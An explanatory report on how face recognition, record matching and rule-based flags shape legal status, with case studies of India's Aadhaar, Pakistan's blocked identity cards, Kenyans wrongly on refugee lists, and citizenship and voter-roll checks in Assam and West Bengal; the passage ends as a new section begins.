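# AI in systems that decide legal status, identity and freedom of movement

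## How registers, permits and identity checks use AI

A register, such as a population register, voter roll or list of lawful residents, is an official list whose entries give or remove a right. A permit allows one person to do one thing, such as take a job, live in a district or cross a border, usually for a limited time. An identity check links a person to a register entry or a permit, for example when a border officer compares a face with a passport photograph. All three depend on legal status, which is a person's category in law (such as citizen, lawful resident, refugee or person without permission to stay) and the rights that come with it.

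In principle, the law determines a person's status and the register only records it. In practice, the register entry often determines how the person is treated, because employers, airline staff and polling clerks cannot assess legal status themselves and rely on the entry. Suppose a clerk types the wrong expiry date into a woman's residence record. Her legal status has not changed, but her employer suspends her, an airline refuses to board her, and a police officer who checks her papers may detain her. If election officials take citizenship from a similar file, an outdated field can prevent a naturalised citizen from voting.

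Authorities have understandable reasons for using software in this work. Automation appeals to the Home Office, the UK's immigration ministry, because it could shrink a politically sensitive backlog, cut costs and free officials for harder cases, according to *The Computer Says So* (Schwarzmann, 2024), a comparison of British, Canadian and US immigration systems by a lawyer who represents migrants.

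### Five jobs for software

Record matching uses software to determine whether entries in two databases concern the same person. This is simple if both databases contain the same reliable identification number for each person. Often they do not, and the software has to compare names, birth dates and addresses. Clerks may misspell names or transliterate them in different ways, and names and addresses change when people marry or move. A false match treats two different people as one, while a false non-match fails to link two records or images of the same person.

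Face and fingerprint matching can make the same two errors. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, separates two tasks. In verification, or one-to-one matching, software compares two images and returns a yes or a no, as at a passport gate. In identification, or one-to-many matching, it compares one image with a gallery and returns a match, a list of candidates or nothing. There is a good case for using software to compare faces. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), rates software far above people at comparing strangers' faces, especially when the people are tired, untrained or short of time.

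Risk scoring estimates how likely a person is to have a feature the authority is looking for, such as a sham marriage or a plan to overstay a visa. A high score usually produces a flag, which marks the person for checking, refusal or restriction.

Sorting puts applications into different queues. Sorting does not formally reject any application, but Schwarzmann points out that an asylum claim classed as non-urgent can wait months or years.

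Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can summarise an interview transcript or draft a letter. If the summary omits the fact a claim depends on, an official who reads only the summary will not notice.

Schwarzmann prefers to call such programs recommendation-making tools, because people remain involved in the decisions. The term is fair, but it does not help an applicant who has never heard of the tool. At the time of writing, the Home Office had not notified any of her clients about such a tool.

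### Fixed rules and learned models

A rule-based system applies conditions that people wrote. For example, it might set a flag if no entry in the citizenship file matches a person's name, birth date and number. A learned model gets its behaviour from training on data instead of from written conditions. For face recognition, FAS explains that engineers train a neural network on pairs of images, adjusting its parameters, typically tens of millions of numbers, so that two pictures of one person score higher and pictures of two people score lower.

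Many of the systems that decide legal status contain no learned model, and calling them AI stretches the term. This report includes them because authorities combine them with learned models, so that a model produces a match and a fixed rule then blocks the person. A wrong flag also does a person the same harm whether it came from a neural network or a line of database code.

A lawyer can dispute a written rule by showing that it misstates the law, but a similarity score contains no legal reasoning to check. However, the lawyer can read the rule only if the authority publishes it. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, distinguishes opacity caused by complexity from opacity caused by deliberate withholding. A secret rule-based system is fully opaque in the second sense.

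### The match threshold

A face recognition program finds the face in each image, reduces it to a list of numbers (the template) and computes a similarity score for two templates. If the score reaches a certain value, the threshold T, the program reports a match. Two rates describe its errors:

- false match rate at T = the share of comparisons between different people that score T or more
- false non-match rate at T = the share of comparisons between two images of one person that score below T

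Raising the threshold T lowers the rate of false matches and raises the rate of false non-matches. No threshold eliminates both errors as long as some pairs of lookalikes score higher than some badly photographed pairs of the same person. Grother stresses that the system's owner sets the threshold to carry out a policy. The software developer cannot make that choice because it depends on which error the owner would rather make.

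Reducing wrong identifications makes a system miss more people, but how many more varies a great deal. In NIST results from May 2026, an iris recognition program was tested with 500,000 people in the database. When it used one eye, cutting wrong identifications from 1% to 0.1% of searches raised the share of missed people from 1.2% to 11.3%. When it used both eyes, the same cut raised misses only from 0.51% to 0.61%. Using more evidence about each person can reduce both kinds of error at once, which adjusting the threshold cannot do.

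Whether a false match or a false non-match does the harm depends on what the match is for. When software searches a list of wanted people, a false match links a person to someone else's record. When people have to match to keep a ration, a vote or a place on a flight, a false non-match takes that right away, and an authority that raises the match threshold, citing security, will produce more false non-matches.

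Face recognition has become very accurate on NIST's tests. NIST reported in 2018 that 0.2% of searches failed to return the right photograph from the database, down from 4% in 2014, and credited the improvement to a type of neural network. In a 2021 simulation of airport boarding, NIST found several algorithms that identified passengers from one scan with an accuracy of 99.5% or better. Lower-ranked products can also do well. In March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, a product that ranked 112th among more than 350 failed to match 1.08% of pairs of border photographs showing the same person, when set to allow one false match in a million comparisons.

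One in a million sounds negligible, and for a passport gate it nearly is. A search multiplies it. If a gallery holds N people and each comparison has a false match rate FMR, then the chance that a search for someone who is not in the gallery returns at least one wrong person is

1 − (1 − FMR)^N, or roughly N × FMR while that product is small.

Grother gives the example of a casino with a list of 500 known cheats and a false match rate of one in a million. Each innocent visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of matching a cheat, so 10,000 visitors a day would cause about five false alarms. If the list held a million people, the formula would give a wrong match in about 63% of searches. This is why *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026), a study of how researchers measure face recognition, puts the rate that large searches may require at one in 100 million or lower. Grother notes that some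 newer algorithms don't follow the formula and keep false alarms roughly constant as the list grows, but an authority would have to test for that.

Investigators often run face searches without a similarity threshold. The software then returns a fixed number of candidates, such as the eight nearest faces, however poor the resemblance. If the right person is not in the database, every candidate is wrong, and avoiding a misidentification depends on the reviewer rejecting them all.

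### From the test to the field

Face recognition test results apply only under conditions similar to those of the test. Grother uses the term "capture envelope" for the range of pose, light, sharpness and expression within which recognition can be expected to work, and he limits turning or tilting of the head to a few degrees. Outside that range, misses increase. False matches also increase, because very small or sharply turned faces can score highly against strangers.

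Accuracy figures also depend on the test images. Many published figures come from public collections of celebrity photographs, and developers train on similar collections. *Contamination at the Operating Point* found that 14% of the people in one standard benchmark were still in a large training set after a published clean-up. NIST avoids this overlap by testing on mugshots, visa photographs and border-kiosk images, which *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) notes are not publicly available. Its figures deserve more trust than a vendor's, but they come from pictures of people in front of an official camera. FAS judges accuracy to be much lower and harder to measure for surveillance images and unwilling subjects. It counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026 that involved a mistaken face match.

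An average error rate also doesn't show how errors differ between groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* reports that false non-matches depend heavily on photography, such as poor exposure of dark skin or a camera at the wrong height for a very tall person. False match rates vary between groups even when the pictures are excellent, and one possible cause is that the training data include too few people from some groups. Grother gives figures for one 2023 algorithm at a single threshold, comparing people of the same sex, age group and country of birth. About one comparison in 16,000 gave a false match among Polish men aged 20 to 35, compared with one in 72 among Nigerian women over 65.

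Ageing increases the other error, in which software fails to match two photographs of the same person. Grother reports that in a search of 1.6 million border-entry photographs, a 2024 algorithm missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose reference picture had been taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. Some algorithms did much better. Old software does much worse. Two programs from 2014 failed to match two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, which programs from 2024 and 2025 matched strongly. A ministry that uses face recognition may be running software from either generation.

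Authorities often say that a person checks every match. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, a study funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested how well people catch false matches. They took pairs of different people whom four commercial algorithms had scored as matches, mixed in some genuine pairs, and showed 801 untrained volunteers twelve pairs each. The volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches at the loosest settings and 21% at the strictest. The rate rose because a strict threshold screens out the easy cases and leaves the closest lookalikes. The volunteers also failed to recognise a third of the genuine pairs.

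Strict thresholds still leave far fewer mistakes in total, because the strictest band was a hundred times rarer than the loosest, while the reviewers' error rate rose only about two and a half times. But each mistake that passes a strict threshold is more likely to get past the person meant to catch it. Field conditions probably make that worse. Edakoth and colleagues used sharp, frontal portraits and did not tell the volunteers the algorithm's conclusion, whereas an officer usually has a blurrier picture and sees the word "match" on the screen. Trained examiners would probably do better than the volunteers.

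### Rare targets and repeated checks

Even a very accurate check can be wrong about most of the people it flags if the base rate, the share of people who really have the feature it looks for, is low. For example, if 0.1% of the 10 million people on a register are ineligible, a check that is right 99% of the time about both eligible and ineligible people would correctly flag about 9,900 people and wrongly flag about 99,900.

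| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly ineligible | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Eligible | 99,900 | 9,890,100 | 9,990,000 |
| All | 109,800 | 9,890,200 | 10,000,000 |

Of the 109,800 people flagged, 99,900 are eligible, or about 91%. This happens without any software malfunction, because eligible people outnumber ineligible people by about a thousand to one, so the 1% of eligible people who are flagged far outnumber the 99% of ineligible people who are. If 10% of the register were ineligible, only 8% of the people flagged by the same check would be eligible. With the original share of ineligible people, the check would have to flag about 1 in 1,000 eligible people, instead of 1 in 100, for even half its flags to be right.

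An authority can reasonably defend such a check as a way of finding 9,900 cases among 10 million if a flag only leads an official to look at the file. The check is much harder to defend in this way if the flag itself cancels the right, or if all 109,800 flagged people must prove their eligibility within a short deadline and some never see the letter asking them to.

Small error rates add up when a person must match several records. Suppose someone must match five independent records, and each comparison has a 1% chance of failing. The chance of passing all five is 0.99^5, or about 95.1%, so about 4.9% of people fail at least once. In a population of 10 million, that is about 490,000 people.

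Failures at different checks are seldom independent. People whose names have several spellings, or whose fingertips are worn down by manual work, tend to fail at every counter. Fewer people therefore fail overall than if errors were independent, but the same people fail each time. The rule for combining the records matters more than either effect. With independent errors, accepting one match out of five instead of requiring all five would cut the chance of failing from 4.9% to one in ten billion. States choose whether to require all the documents or any one of them, and better matching software does little to make up for a bad choice.

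### After the error

Error propagation is the spread of one wrong entry or match to other databases and decisions that rely on it. For example, a clerk records the wrong man as dead, and within weeks his pension stops, his bank freezes his account and his name disappears from the voter roll.

An appeal lets the affected person have a decision reconsidered by someone with the power to change it. If a false match keeps a traveller off a flight, a tribunal that can order the authority to correct the record offers an appeal, but a help desk that can only run the same search again does not. Abiri asks for accessible challenges, impartial review and remedies that repair the rules as well as the individual outcome. Schwarzmann recommends a right of appeal at every stage where a tool is used, along with notice and an explanation, since people rarely challenge what they do not know about.

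A system is entrenched when it has become expensive or politically hard to remove because other systems and decisions depend on it. Once banks, schools and telephone companies ask for the same identity number, a government that wants to abolish the number must first find each of them a replacement.

### Who may decide

Authority is contested when people dispute who may lawfully decide the status or movement of those on a register. For example, a military government and its exiled rival may each issue passports to the same citizens and reject the other's. Accuracy does not settle such a dispute. Abiri defines legitimacy as a widespread belief among those subject to power that it is rightfully exercised, and argues that good performance cannot create that belief. Abiri writes mainly about online platforms and government agencies, but the argument applies more strongly to an army at a checkpoint.

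People have different remedies in three situations. The first is occupation, in which a foreign army controls territory over which it has no sovereignty. Most governments consider Israel's control of the West Bank an occupation. International law gives an occupier temporary powers and duties, and residents typically cannot vote for the government that keeps the register.

A group that seizes power by force, as in Myanmar and Afghanistan in 2021, may acquire registers that an earlier government built for other purposes. If it uses them to look for a former judge or soldier in hiding, a correct match can put that person in danger, and a lower error rate does not protect them.

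Disputes between levels or branches of one government are milder. For example, a national ministry might demand a state's voter file, or a court might forbid an agency to use a database it already has. Both sides accept that the government exists and that someone within it has the authority to decide, so a court can usually settle the dispute, though the agency may have copied the data by then.

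## National identity schemes: India, Pakistan and Kenya

A national identity scheme gives each person a number or card that banks, pension offices and others can use to check who they are. India, Pakistan and Kenya have all shut out people who had a right to what their schemes control, each in a different way. In India, eligible people lose food or pensions because a machine fails to recognise them. Pakistani officials suspend the cards of people whose citizenship they doubt, often before any hearing. Kenya refused cards to citizens because its system had correctly matched their fingerprints to refugee records.

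### How Aadhaar works

India began enrolling residents in Aadhaar in 2009. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) runs the database. By March 2026 the scheme had about 1.34 billion living holders and had carried out more than 170 billion identity checks, according to the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *UIDAI enabling multi-modal authentication, facilitating periodic updation of details and strengthening infrastructure* (2026). An Aadhaar number is proof of identity but not of citizenship, which India decides through other registers.

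At enrolment, an operator records a person's name, birth date and address, scans their fingerprints and irises, and takes a photograph. UIDAI then runs a one-to-many search, comparing the new biometrics with those of everyone already enrolled, to stop one person from getting two numbers. If each comparison had a false match rate of one in 100 million, a new applicant would match about 13 strangers among 1.34 billion records. Combining several fingerprints with both irises makes false matches far rarer.

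Some people cannot enrol at all. The Pulitzer Center's *No Match* (2026), an investigation in the state of Rajasthan, describes Gudiya Kumari, who uses a wheelchair and has had no disability pension since 2022 because she cannot get an Aadhaar number. She travelled to Delhi, where officials of the scheme told her to enrol locally.

Authentication after enrolment is a one-to-one comparison. A shopkeeper or pension agent enters the person's number and scans a finger or face, and UIDAI's server compares the scan with the record stored under that number. If the match fails, the department that pays the benefit decides whether to let the person try another finger, send a one-time password to a registered phone, accept paper documents, or turn the person away.

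In 2018 UIDAI's chief executive told India's Supreme Court that 12% of Aadhaar authentications for government services failed, up from 3.6% in 2013 (Biometric Update, *Aadhaar authentication rate falls to 88 percent*). The court ruled that year that officials could not deny a resident a service for lack of an Aadhaar number, but the ruling does not help much where the only available procedure starts with a fingerprint.

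### Less theft, and fewer people served

Officials argued that Aadhaar would give identity papers to millions of poor people who had none, and that it would stop others from collecting benefits under false or duplicate names. Coverage is now close to universal, but this only partly supports the first claim, because the count of holders includes people who already had a voter card or a ration card.

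The evidence on theft is better, and some of it is favourable. Andhra Pradesh, a southern state, introduced smartcards that checked a fingerprint before paying out pensions and wages from public works. In *Building State Capacity*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2014) studied the rollout, which took place in random order across 158 sub-districts with 19 million people. Payments from the works programme became faster and more predictable, and less money went missing. People did not lose access, and officials had kept paying those who had no card.

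The same three economists found much worse results in Jharkhand, a poor eastern state where Aadhaar authentication became a condition for buying subsidised grain. The state fitted ration shops with connected fingerprint readers, and a lottery determined which of 132 sub-districts got the requirement first. About 15 million people lived in households that drew rations there. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) measured leakage, the gap between the grain the government sent out and the grain households received.

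Requiring authentication did not by itself reduce leakage. A fingerprint check can confirm that a customer came to the shop, but not how much grain the shopkeeper handed over. The state also kept supplying shops according to the number of people on their lists, whatever the machines recorded. On average, households spent slightly more time and money getting their rations. Households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card before the requirement took effect received 10% less by value than similar households in the comparison areas. This could happen even when the fingerprint readers worked correctly, because without a linked number there was no record to compare a fingerprint with.

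Leakage fell only when the state began using the transaction records to decide how much grain to send each shop. It deducted any grain that the records showed the shop should still have. Many shopkeepers no longer had that grain, so their customers got less too. Between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point during the reforms. Muralidharan and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to how the state managed the transition.

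In a rejoinder on the policy site Ideas for India, the economist Jean Drèze and co-authors called the three researchers' summary of these results misleading. They argued that the stock-subtraction episode was too brief to change their own diagnosis, "pain without gain". That phrase fairly describes the randomised part of the study, in which some households lost grain and leakage did not fall. The later fall in leakage was also real, but it came from auditing shopkeepers, a change that the state did not assign by lottery, so the evidence about its cause is weaker. The experiment does not show whether the state needed everyone's fingerprints for that audit.

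### Face authentication

UIDAI has since moved many checks from fingerprints to face authentication, using a system it built itself with machine learning. It introduced the system in October 2022 and had recorded over 1.3 billion transactions by the end of March 2025, according to *UIDAI’s AI-Powered Aadhaar Face Authentication sees over 130.5 Crore transactions*, a 2025 release from the Ministry of Electronics & IT. By November 2025, almost 60% of the digital certificates that pensioners use to prove they are still alive relied on it (Ministry of Electronics & IT, *UIDAI records 231 crore Aadhaar authentication transactions in November*, 2025).

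There are sensible reasons for the change to face checks. Fingerprint readers cost money and fail on worn fingertips, and thieves had learned to copy fingerprints. A face check needs only a phone, and the person has to blink so that a photograph won't pass. According to a UIDAI report cited by the Pulitzer Center, face checks are 84% accurate, compared with 81% for fingerprints and irises.

Rajasthan's social justice department, which pays pensions and scholarships, logged 5.92 million authentication transactions between January and April 2025. Fingerprint requests succeeded 76.27% of the time and face requests 69.11%. On one day in May, 390 of 747 face attempts worked.

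These are rates per attempt, as the state's officials pointed out, and one person may account for several failures. If each attempt independently had a 31% chance of failing, only about 3% of people would fail three times in a row. But the same people tend to fail each time, so the department's figures cannot show how many pensioners never get through. That would require data on failures per person, which UIDAI does not publish. The detailed data held by Rajasthan's data centre are not public either.

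Face recognition software of average accuracy fails to match only about 1% of genuine pairs of border photographs. Much of the difference between that rate and the failures in everyday use probably comes from the conditions and the blink test. Ghisi Devi, a bedridden woman of about 90, has fingers too bent for a fingerprint reader and no phone linked to her identity number. An activist tried to scan her face with a phone in her dark room, but she is hard of hearing and could not follow the instruction to blink. After several minutes of failed attempts, her grandson carried her into the sunlight, where the software accepted her face, but she has to repeat the process in a year.

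One-time passwords sent to a registered phone worked better in Rajasthan, succeeding more than 90% of the time. The department did not consider them reliable enough, because relatives could keep collecting a dead person's pension until the annual check. That risk is real, but an official weighed it against the risk of cutting off living pensioners and chose to accept the second. Before 2016 the postman delivered the pension in cash and took a thumbprint on paper, so he could also see whether the pensioner was alive. The state tested its face app on 15 to 20 people in Jaipur before introducing it.

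The ministry responds to such failures by offering several methods of authentication and letting people update their records. But holders are responsible for updating, and missing an update can also cause problems. Biometric Update reported that UIDAI warned parents in 2025 that it could deactivate the numbers of children who had enrolled before age five and did not renew their biometrics after turning seven.

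### Pakistan: suspending the card

Pakistan's National Database and Registration Authority (NADRA) issues the computerised national identity card, or CNIC. NADRA can block a card in its database. The holder keeps the card, but it fails when an office checks it. In the disputes that reach the courts, an official or a fixed rule, not a machine-learning model, has classed the holder as doubtful.

NADRA establishes identity largely through family records, linking each person's entry to those of their parents, siblings, spouse and children. Applicants can therefore prove descent through relatives who already have cards. This helps people without a birth certificate and makes it harder for an outsider to invent a Pakistani identity, but one bad entry can put a whole family at risk. In *Mohmand*, a case before the Peshawar High Court, brothers complained that a stranger's name had appeared in their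 family tree and that NADRA had then begun proceedings against them and their families. *Court stops Nadra from blocking CNICs of Mohmand family* reports that the judges ordered NADRA not to block their cards while it answered the petition.

If NADRA doubts a family link, it can call the person before a verification board. In 2026 the same court heard from a businessman named Quaid-i-Azam. Aaj News' *PHC halts deportation of man named Quaid-i-Azam over blocked CNIC* reports that NADRA had blocked his card as "suspicious" and told him to bring his uncle to the board, although other members of his family held valid cards. An applicant may be unable to bring a relative who is dead, abroad or on bad terms with him. The judges still sent the man to the board, but Dawn reports that they also barred the authorities from deporting him.

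After a block, one businessman needed a court order against deportation. Pakistanis use the identity card to open bank accounts, register phones, buy property, travel and vote. Arshad Khan, a tea seller who became famous when a photograph of him spread online, lost the use of both his card and his passport. He had a lawyer. NADRA's verification board later confirmed that he and his family were citizens, and NADRA restored his card, Aaj News (2025) reported. It is hard to tell from such cases how many people NADRA has blocked, because they leave out anyone who gives up or cannot pay for a petition.

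NADRA's defenders rightly point out that if a foreigner has obtained a card by fraud, leaving it active during a long inquiry lets the fraud continue. Pakistan has taken in millions of Afghans since the late 1970s, and senators complained in March 2026 that some Afghan nationals held Pakistani cards, according to The News' *CNICs cannot be blocked without court orders* (2026). The objection to NADRA's practice is that it removes the card before asking for proof, so the holder has to argue the case without a document needed for daily life.

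Pakistani courts have mostly accepted this objection. In 2021 the Sindh High Court found that the ordinance which created NADRA contains no power to block cards, in a case that Dawn's *Nadra can’t block CNIC, rules SHC* (2021) describes. NADRA could ask a holder to explain why it should not cancel a card, but only if it had reason to think the person ineligible or the card forged. In 2026 the Sindh High Court set out the requirements more fully:

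- NADRA must give notice with specific allegations and a meaningful chance to reply.
- Doubts about citizenship belong under the Citizenship Act of 1951, and NADRA cannot settle them indirectly by blocking a card.
- NADRA may not disregard its own earlier records without showing fraud, misrepresentation or forged documents.
- A rigid demand for proof from before 1978, with no basis in law, is arbitrary.

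The 1978 rule appeals to officials because its cutoff date falls before most Afghan refugees arrived. But a poor family that owned no land and kept no papers at that time will fail it, however long the family has lived in Pakistan.

Judges have also ordered identity cards blocked. In one case, the Sindh High Court did so to make a man comply with a court judgment. The Supreme Court overturned the order, calling the card a basic necessity and comparing its loss to losing the right to life, The Express Tribune reported. In April 2026 the Lahore High Court barred civil courts from blocking cards to pressure people in civil disputes, according to Dawn's *CNIC not moveable property; can’t be blocked, impounded or attached* (2026).

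The court rulings may not last. In March 2026 a Senate committee approved a bill that would give NADRA an express power to block identity cards. Digital Rights Monitor reported that NADRA had argued that without this power it could not act swiftly while verification was pending. The bill would supply the power the courts found missing, but it would not by itself meet their requirement for notice and a hearing.

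### Kenya: a correct match and a wrong conclusion

Kenya opened camps for Somali refugees in the early 1990s, including the large Dadaab complex in the east. Drought struck the same region, where many Kenyan citizens are ethnic Somalis. Some families registered themselves or their children as refugees to get food. One man told Human Rights Watch (2025) that his parents took him to a camp when he was eight, after their 50 cows died. Four of the 16 people the organisation interviewed had stayed in the camps for only a few days or hours. It estimates that about 40,000 Kenyans ended up in the refugee records.

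Kenyans must apply for an identity card at 18. Officials check the applicant's fingerprints against a national system and refuse a card to anyone who is also listed as a refugee. Amina Saida's parents took her to Dadaab when she was two. In 2022 she showed the registrar her parents' Kenyan cards, but the registrar told her she was from Somalia, according to IPS's *Stateless at Home* (2026).

In such cases the fingerprint software was usually right that the applicant and the child in the camp were the same person. The applicants were refused because of a faulty rule, chosen by officials, that a refugee entry outweighs evidence of Kenyan parents. A more accurate matcher would only have flagged more of these citizens. The matcher may include a learned model, though older fingerprint systems compare the ends and forks of ridges by fixed methods.

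Accounts differ on which database produced the matches. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, gave Kenya access to its registration system in 2016, when the government took over refugee registration. People interviewed by The Elephant, a Kenyan magazine, said officials may search those records when someone applies for a card. UNHCR told the magazine it did not cross-match fingerprints during refugee registration, and the government did not reply. Kenya's registration bureau also took refugees' fingerprints when it processed their papers, so its own system could have produced a match without UNHCR's files.

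Software errors added to the trouble. Ali Noor failed a government review in 2019 because the system recorded his fingerprints as "deformed fingers", according to the Pulitzer Center's *Project Profile* (2026). He got his card in 2025. Another man, Adan Abdi Gase, learned that he was in the refugee system a year after officials had assured him, in response to his question in 2019, that he was not.

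A Kenyan without a national identity card cannot open a bank account, register a phone or get a driving licence. One man finished a college course but never formally graduated because he needed a card to hire the gown. Police also ask for cards at checkpoints on the roads out of the north-east. When two people without cards set out for Nairobi in 2021 to tell members of parliament about the problem, police detained them overnight.

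### Getting off the refugee list

UNHCR's system had no procedure for people to have their records removed, according to Human Rights Watch. Instead, they had to be cleared by government vetting committees, which began work in 2015 and again in 2019. Applicants had to give fingerprints and bring documents, along with relatives or others who could support their claim. Some said the committees wanted their grandparents' identity cards and birth certificates, which few herding families could produce.

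Passing the vetting did not guarantee a card. In 2021 three affected people and Haki na Sheria, a legal aid group in Garissa, sued the government. Two of the three already had clearance letters but were still on the refugee list. The government replied that they had caused their own misfortune by lying, which was a crime, and that it needed time to make sure only citizens got cards.

In *Haki na Sheria Initiative & 3 others v Attorney General* (2025), the High Court of Kenya held that a citizen by birth does not lose citizenship by registering as a refugee. The judge agreed that the families had lied but blamed hunger and the state's failure to provide food and health care. The court gave the government 60 days to remove everyone it had already cleared from the refugee list, and six months to restart vetting for the rest. It refused to declare unvetted people citizens, and it rejected the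 complaint about UNHCR's data sharing for lack of proof. The judgment came almost three and a half years after the petition was filed.

The official counts are difficult to reconcile:

| Date | Source of the figure | People |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Petitioners, in court | 14,762 cleared in Garissa and 4,592 in Wajir |
| May 2022 | The Star | About 12,000 off the refugee list, with cards |
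| April 2026 | Kenya's refugee commissioner, to IPS | At least 14,000 cleared, 26,000 remaining |

Part of the explanation may be that passing a committee, leaving the refugee list and receiving a card are separate steps. The 2022 figure reported by The Star (2022) counts people who had completed all three. Adan Gure told IPS that he passed vetting in 2020, was told to expect his card within three months, and was still waiting in 2026. The commissioner said the work is slow because security and intelligence officers have to check for fraud. Even by her figures, nearly two thirds of the estimated 40,000 had still not been cleared more than a year after the judgment.

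### The new digital identity scheme in court

Kenya's wider identity scheme began as Huduma Namba, a central population register meant to be the "single source of truth" about identity. According to Melbourne Law School, the original design included DNA and GPS coordinates. The High Court struck out both in 2020 and required proper legal safeguards for the rest. A later ruling that the risks to people's data had not been assessed helped end the project.

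Kenya's government replaced Huduma Namba in 2023 with Maisha Namba, a lifelong personal number with a new chip card. The High Court halted it in December 2023, again because there was no data protection assessment, according to Biometric Update's *History repeats with Kenyan High Court blocking Maisha Namba*. The halt stopped people from getting cards, and 600,000 applications were waiting by the time the court lifted it in February 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Maisha Namba issuance to resume as Kenyan High Court lifts injunction*.

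Kenya's high court halted Maisha Namba for a second time in July 2024. According to Biometric Update's *Kenyan high court pauses national digital ID for third time*, the judge reasoned that the damage would be hard to undo if the scheme later proved unconstitutional. The "third time" in the title includes a halt to the earlier scheme. The government argued that delay also did harm, and the court set the halt aside in August, according to Biometric Update. Both arguments have force, because the scheme was becoming entrenched and stopping it left 18-year-olds without the document they need to work.

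Maisha Namba also relies on old data. An official told The Elephant that the government chose to upgrade its existing systems instead of collecting everyone's details again. The scheme therefore uses the population database that includes refugee registrations, and the fingerprint system that led to the refusals. Kenya is adding face and iris recognition to the fingerprint system. These upgrades do not help citizens who are still wrongly listed as refugees.

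In early 2025, President William Ruto ended the special vetting of applicants from border communities. He also made the first card free. But people on the refugee list still had to go through a separate clearance, and witnesses in the main court case against Maisha Namba estimated that the scheme discriminates against five million Kenyans, according to Biometric Update's *Advocates pick privacy, inclusion holds in Kenya’s Maisha Namba digital ID system*. The judges were still hearing that case in March 2025. The state kept issuing cards and had reached 1.7 million by July 2026, according to *Kenya’s Maisha Namba Digital ID Reaches 1.7 Million Cards* (Diarra, 2026). If the judges ruled against the scheme, they would now have to decide what those cardholders should carry instead.

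## Family-tree matching in Assam and West Bengal

An Aadhaar number does not prove that its holder is an Indian citizen. Two registers in the east of the country have tested ancestry instead. Assam drew up a register of citizens, which it published in 2019, and the Election Commission of India, the body that runs the country's elections, rebuilt West Bengal's voter roll in 2025 and 2026. Both exercises relied on family-tree matching, which works as follows:

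1. The authority chooses an old list that it trusts and copies it into a database.
2. A person finds an ancestor on the list, usually a parent or grandparent, and declares the relationship on a form.
3. Software groups everyone who has named the same ancestor into one family tree.
4. The software compares the people in the tree with one another or with the old entry, looking for names, ages or numbers of children that do not fit.
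5. A mismatch produces a flag, and the person has to bring documents to a hearing.

Comparing relatives' forms may expose a person who copies a name from an old voter roll and falsely claims that man as a grandfather, because the real grandchildren's forms may contradict the claim. But the method also makes each person's status depend on what other people wrote. If a clerk mistakenly links a stranger to a man with five children, the stranger and all five children may be flagged, even though the children told the truth.

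### Assam's register

Assam borders Bangladesh, and migration across that border has dominated its politics for decades. Its National Register of Citizens (NRC) was meant to list people who could show that they or an ancestor had been in India before midnight on 24 March 1971, just before Bangladesh's war of independence. Most applicants relied on "legacy data", a 1951 register and the voter rolls up to 1971. Officials digitised these lists and gave the people on them codes. An applicant quoted an ancestor's code and added a document, such as a school certificate, that connected the two.

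Applicants also had to write out their family tree, naming the ancestor's other descendants. Software assembled a second tree from all the applications that quoted the same code, and officials called families to hearings when a rule-based comparison of the two lists found a mismatch. An honest applicant could fail this check because a half-brother from his father's second marriage had not listed him.

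The final list of August 2019 included 31.1 million people and left out 1.9 million. Foreigners Tribunals, not the list, decide whether someone is legally a foreigner, and the person has to prove citizenship to them. An excluded person needs a rejection slip before going to a tribunal, and seven years after the list the central government had not begun to issue any, according to Hindustan Times' *Yet to begin issuing rejection slips to 1.9 million left out* (2026). Assam has about 100 tribunals, so each would receive about 19,000 cases if everyone left out appealed.

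People on the register have not gained much either. None of them has received the national identity card that should follow, according to a July 2026 petition described in Debayan Roy's *Plea before Supreme Court to issue ID cards*. Assam's government asked the Supreme Court for two more months to reply, according to The Sentinel's *Assam Government Seeks 2 Months From SC to Reply*.

The tribunals have continued to judge people who reach them by other routes, such as a police referral. One tribunal declared Hamida Begum a foreigner in December 2018, before the register was complete. She lost in the High Court in 2020 and in the Supreme Court in 2025, and the Supreme Court refused to review its decision in March 2026. She had left a detention camp on bail, but officers took her back into custody on one of her regular visits to report to a police station. In November 2026 the Gauhati High Court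 refused to release her because the state was preparing to expel her. Daily Pioneer's *1.16 lakh declared foreigners yet to be held in Assam* reports that the judges also complained of 116,946 people whom tribunals had declared foreigners but the state had neither caught nor expelled by June (a lakh is 100,000). That figure is separate from the 1.9 million people whom the register left out.

### West Bengal's voter roll

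West Bengal, Assam's neighbour, also borders Bangladesh and has about 76 million voters. Leaders of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which governs India, had long said that illegal migrants filled the state's voter roll and that the state's governing party, the Trinamool Congress, protected them. In June 2025 the Election Commission announced a Special Intensive Revision (SIR), in which voters have to register again. It began in Bihar and spread to 12 more states and territories, including West Bengal.

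The Commission used West Bengal's 2002 roll as its trusted list. People on that roll qualified for the new one. Registered voters who were not on it had to link themselves to a relative who was, a step called mapping. In October 2025 Gyanesh Kumar, the Chief Election Commissioner, presented mapping as a way to spare voters paperwork, because anyone the software could link to the 2002 roll would not need to show documents. By that measure it went fairly well, with only about 3.2 million voters still unmapped in the draft roll of 16 December.

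The Commission then added another test for people who had already passed. The Reporters' Collective, a group of investigative journalists, found that, weeks before the draft rolls were due, the Commission had switched on software that searched the family links for "logical discrepancies". By mid-December the software had flagged 13.1 million voters in West Bengal, about 17% of the total.

The rules had also flagged 23.5 million voters in Madhya Pradesh, about 41% of the state's total. Madhya Pradesh is in central India and has no foreign border. Since the rules flagged so many voters there, a flag cannot be strong evidence that someone is an illegal migrant.

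### The rules and the families that break them

National Herald's *ECI releases breakdown of 91.46 lakh ‘logical discrepancy’ cases* gives the Commission's count for most of the rules after a first review reduced the total to 9.1 million cases. The figure for sex comes from a larger count in The Wire, an Indian news site.

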